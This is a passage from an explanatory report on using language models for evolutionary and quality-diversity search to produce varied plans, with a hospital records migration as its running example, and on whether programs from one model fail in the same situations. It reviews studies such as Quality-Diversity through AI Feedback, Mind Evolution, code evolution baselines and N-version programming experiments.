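| 1 stage | All records in one weekend | All records in one weekend, with the old system kept in use for another week | Both systems side by side for a month |
| 2–5 stages | Outpatients on Saturday, inpatients on Sunday | Two buildings, a week apart | Four departments, one a week |
| 6 stages or more | Twelve wards in turn over one weekend | One ward a day | One ward a week |

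The variety in this set of plans is useful against an outage. If the new system fails on the first weekend, the three plans in the first column fail too, because the hospital has already switched off the old system or is about to. The other six keep the old system running for longer, so staff could go back to using it.

But all nine plans can depend on the identifiers matching, so a mismatch could make them all fail even if the grid is full and the QD-Score is high. More searching wouldn't reliably help, because a plan that checks the identifiers has to outscore the plan already in its cell, and the score doesn't reward checking. The archive would protect such a plan if one of the features recorded whether a plan checks its data first, but somebody would have to think of that feature, and it is difficult to choose features that track failure.

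### A language model in place of the simulator

MAP-Elites needs a way to alter a candidate, measure its features and score it. For a robot, a program can do this by changing some numbers at random and running a simulation. Random changes to the letters of a written plan would produce nonsense, and there is no simulator for a hospital's records department. Bradley, Dai and colleagues used language models for all three tasks in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023).

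In Bradley and colleagues' main experiments, the program put texts from the archive into a prompt, and a model with 13 billion parameters continued with a new text of the same sort. A separate model supplied the descriptor by classifying each text, for example as a romance or a horror story. The probabilities it gave the two answers set the text's place on a scale between them. The same model also answered a yes-or-no question about quality or relevance, and the probability of "yes" became the score. Equal steps along the descriptor scale didn't correspond to equal changes in the text, so the researchers made the cells narrower towards the ends.

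They tested the method on three kinds of writing:

| Domain | What the model wrote | Features of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | A view on eating vegetables and plant-based food | Negative to positive |
| Stories | A short story about a spy and a politician | Romance to horror, happy to tragic ending, or both |
| Poetry | A poem on any subject | Five forms and five tones |

Experiments on opinions and stories compared the archive with four alternatives. The first sampled repeatedly from a fixed prompt with three examples written by hand, and the second shuffled the order of those examples. The third added every new text to a pool and drew its examples from there. The fourth kept only the 100 highest-scoring texts in its pool, so it searched for quality but not variety. Every method produced 2,000 texts in each of five runs. The archive had a significantly higher QD-Score than all four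 alternatives, but the feedback model that guided the archive also calculated the QD-Score, which gave the archive an advantage.

Human readers saw much less difference. They rated a selection of the texts for quality and category without knowing which method had produced them. Texts from the archive averaged 3.900 for quality, compared with 4.133 for the fixed prompt. Bradley and colleagues also calculated a version of the QD-Score from the human ratings, which was 0.772 for the archive, 0.767 for the fixed prompt and between 0.606 and 0.696 for the other methods. The readers were co-authors and colleagues, and the numbers are averages over small sets of texts. On this evidence, the archive clearly did better than the weaker alternatives but only about as well as repeated sampling from a good prompt.

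The readers' labels were more encouraging. For texts from the archive, a reader and the model chose the same category 83% of the time, while two readers agreed 80% of the time. So a language model can judge whether a story is a romance about as consistently as people can. It is harder to judge whether a hospital plan depends on matching identifiers, because the plan may never mention them.

In the poetry test, GPT-4 wrote, labelled and scored the poems. After 200 poems, the archive had a QD-Score of 130 out of a possible 250. Asking for 200 poems with no guidance gave 76, and rewriting the same starting poem each time gave 99. The search still left some cells empty, including some for limericks. Bradley and colleagues then improved the results by naming a random form and tone in the rewriting prompt. A simpler method, which asked for a new poem in a random form and tone instead of rewriting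 an existing one, did equally well. The archive method did better only with an older version of GPT-4.

That result matters for the hospital because its nine cells are easy to describe in words. The managers could ask directly, for example, for a plan with six or more stages in which both systems run for at most two days. If the model can write a plan for each cell on request, nine requests might fill the grid about as well as a long search. An archive is more useful when the model can't write a plan for a cell directly, or when repeated revision improves plans a lot.

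### Descriptors since 2023

Later systems have changed how the search measures differences between texts. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) calculate the descriptor from an embedding of the text and features that a program can measure, instead of asking a model for a label. For code, these features include length, complexity and whether it uses loops or recursion. For creative writing, they are sentiment, formality and reading difficulty. The system also evolves part of the prompt as a list of numbers. Guo and colleagues report that their system filled 46.4% more of the grid than Bradley and colleagues' method.

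A calculated descriptor has the same value every time it is computed for a plan, while a label assigned by a model may change. But an archive of hospital plans sorted by formality and reading difficulty would fill up with different wordings of one plan, the weekend move.

*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) uses features that are closer to strategy. The task is to answer questions by writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One small model writes the queries. A second model uses examples of correct queries to list possible approaches, including some that the examples don't use. It then labels each new query with its approach. The descriptor combines this label with structural features that a program extracts from the query. At each step, the search chooses a target approach, giving priority to those missing from the archive, and has the first model rewrite an existing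 query to use it. A program runs the new query. If the query is correct, it goes in the cell for the approach it actually used, which may not be the one requested. If the cell already holds a query, the search keeps the shorter one.

Moussa and colleagues used the archive to train the first model while also rewarding it for correct answers. They then counted the distinct correct strategies among 128 answers to each question, using a program that compares the structure of the queries, so mistakes by the labelling model couldn't inflate the count. The trained model averaged 9.1 strategies per question, compared with 7.4 for a version trained on ordinary samples collected with the same generation budget and about 3 for one trained with rewards alone. The two versions trained on stored queries gave at least one correct answer to almost the same share of questions (74.8% and 75.6%).

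This is better evidence of different strategies than a QD-Score, because the researchers measured the result separately from the search. But like d'Aliberti and colleagues' method, it needs a program that recognises correct answers and a developer who can retrain the model.

### How one model's biases return

An archive keeps a strategy from disappearing just because the model seldom writes it. But if the hospital's managers use one model for the whole search, that model's biases can affect the archive in three ways, because it writes the offspring, assigns the descriptors and gives the scores.

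Choosing parents evenly doesn't guarantee varied offspring. The hospital's model might turn a ward-by-ward parent back into a weekend move because it tends to write weekend moves. If 90% of offspring were weekend moves whatever the parent, nine requests in ten would produce plans that mostly compete for one cell. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty either because no candidate with those features exists or because the search failed to produce one. The managers would see an empty cell either way, and might conclude that nobody can move 12 wards in one weekend when in fact the model doesn't write such plans.

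Errors in the descriptor can make an archive look more varied than it is. Suppose a plan moves all the records in one weekend but trains the staff in six groups beforehand. If the model counts the training groups as stages, the plan goes into the bottom row of the grid. The archive then holds two weekend moves in different cells, and one of them may be taking the place of a ward-by-ward plan. A person could catch this error by reading the plan, and a program could count simple features such as dates.

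Bias in the score affects which plan survives within each cell. A model that gives higher scores to familiar plans would tend to remove unusual versions, including those with an unusual precaution. Keeping only the highest scorer also favours plans that the evaluator has overrated. If 100 equally good plans compete for one cell and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score will be about 2.5 points too high on average.

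Bradley and colleagues found signs of this. Their model's quality scores mostly agreed with human ratings, but the agreement weakened for texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. They suspect the search had found phrasings that earned a high score without being good. As one remedy, they suggest using several evaluating models, in the hope that these make unrelated mistakes.

The biases can also reinforce one another. If the model has learned nothing about mismatched identifiers, it will write plans without a check for them, won't use such a check to tell plans apart, and won't lower the score of a plan that lacks one. Nothing in the archive would then show that the check was missing.

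### Several models with one archive

*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tests one possible remedy, using different models to write the offspring. The task is Core War, a game in which short programs called warriors share a simulated memory and try to crash one another. The archive sorts warriors by two features: the length of the code multiplied by how long the warrior usually survives, and the share of memory it touches. A warrior's score depends on how well it survives against a set of opponents. The simulator supplies both the features and the score, and language models only write the warriors, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of the effect of the writing model's biases.

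In one condition, a single model worked alone and made 250 calls in each round. In the other two, four copies of the search ran in parallel with 62 calls each, or 248 in total, so extra computing can't explain the differences between conditions. The four copies all used the same model in one of these conditions, and used GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other. After each round, every copy sent its best warrior to the other three, where it served as an opponent and could fill an empty cell. At the end, Donaghy and Rastogi merged the four archives and kept the best warrior for each cell.

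| Condition | Cells filled | QD-Score |
|---|---|---|
| One model working alone | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies with the same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four copies with different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the search into four copies with the same model filled slightly fewer cells than running one model alone. Using different models across the copies filled about 22 percentage points more of the cells than using the same model four times. When the copies exchanged warriors, a warrior from a different model belonged in an empty cell 42% to 48% of the time, compared with 9% to 35%, depending on the model, when all the copies used the same one.

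Donaghy and Rastogi also tested the best warriors against a fixed set of human-written opponents. With mixed models, they beat or tied 70% to 85% of these opponents, depending on the model. All four models averaged higher than in the other two conditions, but several of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 70% in the mixed condition and 65% when it worked alone. Part of that gain may come from stronger models, because the copy running Haiku could use their warriors as parents.

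The difference in cells filled is the most useful result, but it has weaknesses. Donaghy and Rastogi give one figure for the same-model condition instead of one for each model, so the strongest of the four might have filled nearly as many cells on its own. They don't state how many runs they averaged. They write in one graph's caption that the same-model condition had the highest final QD-Score, which contradicts their table. They tested only Core War. They also work for Gensyn, which develops the networking software used in the experiment.

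If the result holds for plans, a second model could help the hospital fill cells that the first one seldom reaches. Adding that model would help against mismatched identifiers only if one of the models wrote a plan that checks for them, and the evaluator scored that plan high enough for it to keep its cell. In Core War, a warrior that relies on a false assumption loses fights in the simulator, which lowers its score. The hospital's evaluator has no similar test, so a plan with a false assumption could keep a high score.

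## Whether evolutionary search finds more than repeated sampling

An evolutionary search is worth running only if it finds better or more varied plans than repeated sampling with the same resources. In a fair test, both methods have the same model, task description, evaluator and budget. The only difference is that the evolutionary search stores earlier plans and includes some of them in its prompts for new ones. Few published comparisons meet this standard, partly because researchers measure the budget in different ways.

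### Counting the budget

Most researchers compare search methods by counting proposals, the candidates that a search sends to its evaluator. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out that an evolutionary proposal uses more tokens than an independent sample, because its prompt contains the current program and part of the archive as well as the task description. They analysed 600 runs of three search systems on five optimisation tasks. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000. With equal numbers of proposals, evolution therefore used nearly six times as many tokens.

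When repeated sampling had the same number of tokens, evolutionary search's lead was 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of task and system, and it fell slightly behind in one. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. In that problem, points must be placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal proposals made little difference, despite the sixfold gap. On average, evolution's best score was 1.09 times that of repeated sampling with equal proposals and 1.07 times with equal tokens. Repeated sampling had almost stopped improving, so extra samples added little. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger budget might have widened its lead. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* reports the same pattern for programs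 that control mobile networks. Over 64 proposals per run, three versions of evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first draws. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved and colleagues also found that the ranking of evolutionary systems changes with the budget.

If a person has to read and judge every hospital plan, their time costs far more than the model's, so the managers should compare the methods at an equal number of plans rather than an equal number of tokens.

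### Travel plans in ordinary language

The closest experiment to the hospital's task is by Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*. Their method, Mind Evolution, evolves written plans in four separate populations called islands:

1. The model writes five plans independently and revises each three times, which gives an island its first 20 plans.
2. A program scores every plan and lists the constraints it breaks.
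3. For each new plan, the search picks up to five parents from the island. It favours high scorers but sometimes picks weaker plans, and one time in six it uses no parents at all.
4. The model first takes the role of a critic, which analyses the parents and the program's feedback. It then takes the role of an author and writes one new plan that can combine ideas from several parents. Three more rounds of criticism and revision follow.
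5. After each generation, the search copies an island's five best plans to the next island.
6. Every three generations, the search clears the two islands with the lowest average scores and refills them with strong plans from elsewhere. The model chooses these from the 15 highest scorers and looks for plans that differ substantially.

The search stops when a plan passes every check or after ten generations, so it writes at most 800 plans.

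The researchers used three sets of planning problems. In TravelPlanner, the model chooses transport, hotels and restaurants within a budget. In Trip Planning, it chooses the order in which to visit several cities, using only direct flights. In Meeting Planning, it schedules as many meetings as it can. Every method in the table used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model. The amounts in brackets are the average cost per problem at October 2024 prices.

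| Method | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5.6% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Best of up to 800 independent plans | 55.6% ($0.47) | 77.2% ($0.10) | 69.4% ($0.39) |
| Ten plans, each revised over 80 turns | 82.8% ($2.75) | 74.4% ($3.23) | 62.0% ($2.53) |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% ($0.29) | 96.2% ($0.17) | 85.0% ($0.52) |

On TravelPlanner, Mind Evolution solved far more problems than repeated sampling and cost less, because it usually found a valid plan sooner. Mind Evolution cost 70% more than repeated sampling on Trip Planning and 33% more on Meeting Planning, so those comparisons aren't quite equal. More samples would have narrowed the gaps on those two tasks, but probably not closed them.

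### Feedback and variety in Mind Evolution

Mind Evolution differs from repeated sampling in several ways. To separate their effects, Lee, Fischer and colleagues tested versions of the search with some parts switched off. Each row of the following table adds one part to the row above.

| Version of the search | TravelPlanner problems solved |
|---|---|
| Islands, parents and selection by score | 46.1% |
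| Plus the critic | 71.1% |
| Plus task-specific instructions for the critic | 76.1% |
| Plus the evaluator's written feedback | 91.1% |
| Plus the model's choice of dissimilar plans for cleared islands | 95.6% |

The first version solved fewer problems than repeated sampling, which solved 55.6%, so keeping a population and building on its best members was not enough to beat independent drafts on this task. The critic and the written feedback accounted for most of the improvement. Choosing dissimilar plans added 4.5 points, or eight problems out of 180. The parts might have contributed different amounts if they had been added in a different order, since a critic is probably more useful when it has feedback to interpret.

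A separate test suggests that variety matters more on some problems. For trips to ten cities, the search solved 87.5% of problems when it split its plans among four islands and 77.4% when it kept them in a single large population. Both versions generated up to 800 plans and received feedback, so the islands account for the ten-point difference.

Revising ten plans separately, with feedback but no shared population, did much better than repeated sampling on TravelPlanner but somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Each series of revisions starts from one draft and may never correct a poor choice of route, whereas repeated sampling drafts up to 800 plans from scratch.

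Lee, Fischer and colleagues suggest why repeated sampling did so badly on TravelPlanner in particular. Its evaluator enforces common-sense rules that aren't in the problem descriptions, such as returning to the city of departure and not visiting the same restaurant twice. A model that gets feedback can learn these rules, but one that writes each draft independently can satisfy them only by luck or good judgement. If this is right, adding the rules to the prompt would have helped repeated sampling with almost no extra compute.

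### Simple baselines for evolving programs

Evolutionary search has a less impressive record in the larger field of searching for better programs. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models rewrite programs, an evaluator runs them, and the system builds on the promising ones. It has improved several mathematical bounds, but those results don't show that the elaborate parts of the system were necessary.

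Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared evolutionary search with two much simpler methods. The first is repeated sampling, which for the mathematical problems meant drawing up to 2,000 programs and keeping the best. In the second, sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes 20 programs, then 20 more with three randomly chosen working programs and their scores in each prompt. This continues for ten generations before starting again. The method has no archive and doesn't favour high-scoring programs.

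AlphaEvolve is not open to outside researchers, so the comparison uses other evolutionary systems. The last two columns give the number of problems on which each simple method matched or beat the evolutionary system.

| Problems | Budget for each problem | Evolutionary system | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 | 6 |
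| 10 optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |

In a fourth domain, the methods searched for procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with up to ten calls to a model. When the researchers retested the selected procedures, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and repeated sampling. Both methods had selected procedures that scored well partly by chance, and these procedures did worse than asking the model the question several times and taking the most common answer.

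These results are evidence against complicated evolutionary systems more than against evolution itself. Sequential sampling shows the model earlier programs and their scores, and Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simple form of code evolution. Plain repeated sampling did worse than the evolutionary system on five of the nine mathematical problems and eight of the ten competitions. The mathematical comparison uses only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because the runs were expensive.

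On the Heilbronn problem with 11 points, methods that build on earlier programs again did better than repeated sampling. Repeated sampling scored 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and sequential sampling 0.0365. ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery for choosing among earlier programs gave it no advantage over sequential sampling.

Gideoni and colleagues attribute much of the success of evolutionary systems to decisions that people make before the search starts, such as how to formulate the problem. For the uncertainty inequality, a bound where lower is better, all the methods improved the previous value of 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all the methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

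The prompt's contents also affect the comparison. ShinkaEvolve found its best arrangement of 26 circles in a square in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because someone wrote them to correct ShinkaEvolve's usual mistakes.

### Archives, islands and candidates per call

Two studies changed one part of an AlphaEvolve-style system at a time. One of them, *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), compared MAP-Elites archives with a simple list of the highest-scoring programs on the problem of packing 32 circles into a square. Only the versions with an archive beat AlphaEvolve's published score, though the best result exceeded it by just 0.06%. Each version had three runs, and in a separate analysis of the full system, one of three runs fell short of AlphaEvolve.

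Preserving different approaches may not be how the archive helped, because the features Assumpção and colleagues recommend are a program's score and running time, and neither identifies an approach.

The researchers also varied how islands exchange programs. Exchange only between neighbouring islands worked best. Exchange among all the islands did only slightly better on average than no exchange, which they attribute to a loss of variety.

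The other study, *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), compared having the model write several alternative programs in one reply with making separate requests that contained the same parent program and examples. Both versions evaluated about 798 programs per run. On the one problem used for this test, where lower is better, the average result was 0.331 with joint replies and 0.347 with separate requests, a difference several times the variation between runs. This result doesn't depend on an archive, and it agrees with Kang and Zhang's finding that a model repeats itself less when it can see the alternatives it has already written.

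Yang, Zhong and colleagues also tried adjusting the number of candidates, asking for more when an island stopped improving. On a circle-packing problem, this reached a high score after about 212 programs, compared with 369 for the best fixed number of candidates, but the final scores were the same. The researchers caution that two programs with different code are not necessarily independent.

### Why feedback can matter so much

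The two lines of evidence are consistent if feedback is the main advantage of evolutionary search. Suppose a hospital plan must satisfy eight rules that the prompt doesn't mention, and each draft has an even chance of satisfying each one. An independent draft satisfies all eight with a probability of (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, so repeated sampling would need 256 drafts on average. If an evaluator instead identifies one broken rule at a time, and the model can correct it without breaking another, the first draft needs four corrections on average and at most eight.

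This advantage disappears if the prompt already states the rules and the model follows them. It is also much smaller if the evaluator returns only a score. TravelPlanner is close to the favourable case, because its feedback reveals unstated rules. In circle packing, the prompt states the whole problem, and the model can't tell from a low score what to change.

The machine-learning competitions fall between these cases. The first version of a program almost never ran without errors, often because of details in the data that the task description didn't mention. Gideoni and colleagues therefore had to let both simple methods correct their programs in response to error messages, so even the "independent" samples relied on feedback.

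In the Heilbronn problem, a stored program is useful even if the only feedback is a number, because the model can keep improving a good arrangement by small changes. Drafting a hospital plan is probably somewhat similar, since a sound timetable takes several revisions.

### One good plan or several different ones

In these benchmarks, a search succeeds when it finds one good solution, so success is little evidence of how different the other surviving plans are. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compares searches that use different models and finds that more novelty alone did not lead to better results. The successful searches tended to make frequent small improvements.

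Making small improvements to the best plan tends to leave only plans that descend from a single draft. This would happen eventually even without selection. If each generation has ten plans, and each plan has one parent chosen at random from the previous generation, the whole population descends from one of the original ten in fewer than 20 generations on average. Favouring high scorers usually makes this happen sooner. Splitting the population into islands slows the process, but copying the best plans between islands speeds it up.

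Evolutionary searches can narrow in different ways. *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (2026) traces the ancestry of candidates in two example runs. One had several branches and combined two distant lineages near the end, while the other mostly made local changes within a single lineage.

The model can narrow the search even when nothing selects for quality. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model alter a small program 300 times in succession and accepted every valid change. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the variation came from substituting details, such as "left" for "right", within the same structure. A conventional program making random changes did not narrow the search comparably. The programs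 used a very small language, so written plans might have more room to vary, but a long series of revisions doesn't guarantee new strategies.

For the hospital, a single lineage is risky when the evaluator misses a requirement. Suppose a ninth rule requires the plan to check the patient identifiers, but the evaluator doesn't test for it. Suppose also, generously, that half of the first drafts include the check. If all ten final plans descend from one draft and no revision adds or removes the check, there is a 50% chance that none of them has it. If the managers instead correct ten independent drafts separately, that chance is 1 in 1,024.

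Correcting each draft separately uses the evaluator's feedback without letting one draft replace the others. The drawback, as the results for Trip Planning and Meeting Planning show, is that a poor draft can't be improved with a solution from a better one. Managers who want one plan that passes every known check should select among the drafts and combine them, but those more worried about what the checks leave out have a good reason to keep the drafts apart.

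### When no reliable evaluator exists

Mind Evolution used programs that could check every constraint in the benchmark. Lee, Fischer and colleagues note that a language model could replace these programs, but left this to later work because its feedback can be unreliable. Mind Evolution's success rates therefore don't carry over to a hospital plan whose main risks no program can check.

Even an evaluator that runs code can give a high score to a program that doesn't do the task. In one task studied by Oved and colleagues, a program had to schedule 300 transactions. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three, and the evaluator gave it about five times the best score from repeated sampling. Selection then spread this shortcut, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, evolution's lead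 over repeated sampling in that comparison fell to 2%.

A mistaken evaluator has a more limited effect in repeated sampling, where it may choose the wrong draft but doesn't change the others. In an evolutionary search, its feedback also shapes what the model writes next. For example, a critic might recommend removing the identifier check as a waste of staff time, and later plans would then lack it.

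The managers can limit this damage by having the evaluator give feedback only on what it can check, such as dates, staffing levels and costs. They can also save all the first drafts before the search begins. If someone later discovers that the identifiers don't match, a discarded draft may already contain the check.

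## Whether plans from one model fail in the same situations

Two plans from one model can use different strategies and still fail in the same situation, as the weekend and ward-by-ward moves would if the hospital's patient identifiers didn't match. The experiments that measure shared failure use computer programs, numerical estimates and factual answers instead of plans. Most of them build on N-version programming, which software engineers began working on in the 1970s. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and the output that most versions agree on is used. This protects against a mistake only if most versions get that input right.

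### Difficult situations

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model of why separately written programs can fail together. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, apply it to programs written by language models. Each situation has a difficulty, which is the probability that a randomly drawn version fails in it. For the hospital, a difficulty of 0.5 would mean that half of the model's drafts fail in that situation. Two independent drafts both fail there with a probability of 0.5², or 0.25. Over all situations:

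chance that both fail = average of difficulty² = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If every situation were equally difficult, the variance would be zero and the two plans would fail independently. Because the variance can't be negative, two plans from the same source can't be less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

Suppose each plan fails half the time in a tenth of situations and never fails in the rest. One plan then fails in 5% of situations. If two plans' failures were unrelated, both would fail in 0.05², or 0.25%, of situations. Instead, both fail in a quarter of the difficult tenth, or 2.5% of situations, which is ten times as often. They fail together this often only because the same situations are difficult for both, not because one plan influenced the other.

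### Noise that looks like diversity

Engineers often measure the value of a second version by dividing one version's failure rate by the rate at which both fail. A higher ratio may not mean more useful diversity. For example, a higher temperature could raise the ratio by giving every plan an independent 5% chance of a serious error, such as a wrong date, in every situation.

| | One plan fails | Both plans fail | Ratio |
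|---|---|---|---|
| All situations equally difficult | 5% | 0.25% | 20 |
| A tenth of situations difficult | 5% | 2.5% | 2.0 |
| The same, plus a 5% chance of error everywhere | 9.75% | 3.0% | 3.3 |

The ratio rises from 2.0 to 3.3, although single plans fail almost twice as often and pairs fail together more often. Random errors seldom coincide, so adding them makes failures look less related, and the ratio alone can make noise look like diversity.

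A real change of strategy can have the opposite effect on these numbers. Suppose the hospital has a 5% chance of an outage, which defeats only strategy A, and a separate 5% chance of mismatched identifiers, which defeat all three strategies. At T = 1, when 96% of drafts use A, a single plan fails 9.8% of the time and two plans both fail 9.6% of the time. If raising the temperature to 2 had no effect except to reduce A's share to 78%, those rates would fall to 8.9% and 8.1%. The hospital would be safer, though the ratio would rise only from 1.02 to 1.11. To judge a method, the managers need to know how often all their plans fail together, which they can't work out from the ratio alone.

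Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions from two different sources. The chance that both fail is then the product of the two average difficulties plus the covariance, which is positive if the same situations are difficult for both sources but, unlike the variance, can be negative. For example, a second model's plans might also fail half the time in a tenth of situations. If that is the same tenth, a plan from each model will fail together as often as two plans from the first model, whereas if it is a different tenth, they will never fail together.

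### Programs from the same model

Knight and Leveson (1986) compared 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in programs from twelve language models. They used 224 programming-contest problems, five programming languages and three styles of prompt, and drew five programs for each combination at T = 0.6. They discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other, and the remaining 40.2% passed every test.

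They then simulated majority votes and compared the gain in reliability with the gain from independent failures. Suppose a single program is completely correct 60% of the time, and a vote among three programs with independent failures would be correct 80% of the time. A vote that achieves 0.27 of that 20-point gain will be correct about 65% of the time.

| Programs in the vote | Share of gain, three programs | Share of gain, five programs |
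|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Two or more models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Two or more languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Two or more styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Sets from one model realised about a quarter of the possible gain, and mixed sets less than half. The possible gain was calculated as if all tests were equally difficult, so Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict a shortfall even though no program influenced another. Partly for this reason, Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests separately from edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. They scored each pair of programs by how far their shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance, with zero meaning no excess. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The gap between pairs from one model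 and pairs from different models also grew, from 0.36 to 0.78. An outage on the weekend of a move is more like an edge case than an ordinary input, so the failures of drafts from one model will probably overlap most in the situations the managers are most worried about.

Programs written for different styles of prompt overlapped almost as much as programs written for the same style, even though one style asked for unconventional or creative solutions. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that a model repeats itself less when it lists several approaches in one reply, because Nogueira and colleagues requested each program separately, so the model couldn't see what it had already written. The result suggests that adding "be creative" to ten separate requests for a hospital plan would do little to reduce shared failures.

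Different patterns of failure can also have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, which required working out how values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs had the same underlying fault: they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of its layout. Eleven of the 34 came from one small model. Two hospital plans could similarly fail in different places, one at the laboratory and the other at the pharmacy, because both rely on the identifiers matching.

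### A mistake that voting can't remove

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that can run tools and correct their own work. As in the original experiment, the task was to write a program that uses a set of radar points to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 preliminary tests. They then ran these 48 on a million random inputs.

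At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Majority voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the vote failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. About 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs.

These averages overstate how well voting protected against the main shared mistake. One very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of single-program failures, and a vote easily outweighs one bad program. The remaining counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, a randomly chosen program would have a 37.5% chance of containing that fault. At least two of three randomly chosen programs would contain it 31% of the time, almost exactly the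 share of groups that failed at all. Voting therefore nearly eliminated isolated mistakes, but it reduced the risk from the shared one only from about 38% to 31%.

The most common mistake was in a geometric check. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Ron and colleagues found this mistake in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents. They traced a smaller group of failures to a specification passage about angles that could be read in two ways.

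The experiment has only one program for each combination, so it doesn't show the effect of sampling the same model repeatedly. It shows that changing the model and the tools around it may not remove a mistake that most models tend to make. A hospital's request for a plan is much vaguer than this specification, so different models have more opportunities to misread it in the same way.

### Temperature and pairs of programs

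Almeida and colleagues generated programs for three old contest problems using 14 models and four programming languages. They varied the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 on the 12 models that allowed it. They discarded programs that failed every test, then calculated the ratio of single to joint failure for pairs generated at the same temperature. A pair fails only if both programs are wrong, which is the same standard as coverage, where one correct output is enough.

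For two of the problems, 3n+1 and Factovisors, the ratio rose with temperature to peaks of 3.51 and 4.73 at T = 1.5. For the third, Factors and Factorials, it stayed near 1.15. Almost all the programs for that problem failed nearly every test, possibly because they printed the answers in the wrong format, and changing the temperature didn't correct the error.

As the ratios rose, the number of valid Factovisors programs fell from 3,723 at T = 0.5 to 1,964 at T = 1.5. The design implies about 4,800 attempts at each temperature, so the valid share dropped from about 78% to 41%. Two random attempts would both be invalid about 5% of the time at the lower temperature and 35% of the time at the higher one. Programs that don't compile and plans that turn into gibberish are easy to spot and replace, so this loss may be acceptable if the remaining outputs really are more diverse.

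It's unclear whether they are. Almeida and colleagues report ratios but not the average failure rate at each temperature, and the invented example above shows that a ratio can rise while joint failure gets worse. Another of their results suggests a different explanation, that the models kept failing on the same tests at every temperature. When they paired each model's program with one written by a person, the ratios didn't change with temperature, staying at about 2.34 on 3n+1. On that problem, about 43% of the human programs had failed on each of 3,725 difficult tests, out of 5,000. If the models' programs failed only on those tests, a human partner would fail alongside them 43% of the time, giving a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.43, or about 2.3. Random errors spread over all the tests would have pushed the ratio up, because people did better on the remaining tests.

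If so, the ratio for pairs of model programs could have risen because fewer of the surviving programs were faulty. When all faulty programs fail on the same tests, the ratio is 1 divided by the faulty share, so it rises from 2.5 to 3.5 when that share falls from 40% to 28.5%. Almeida and colleagues pooled the programs of all the models, so if the weaker models lost the most programs at T = 1.5, the remaining pool would have become more reliable without any single model's programs becoming more varied. The result is therefore weak evidence that a higher temperature makes one model's plans fail in different situations.

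The stable ratios also suggest that human planners could add variety that changing the temperature can't. On the 3,725 tests that 43% of human programs failed, only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models failed. On Factovisors, among programs with the same low failure rate, a pair of one human and one model program had a ratio of 407, compared with 212 for two human programs and 119 for two model programs. However, the human programs were written before language models were common, and people who now use those models at work may make more of the same mistakes as the models.

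### Changing the programming language

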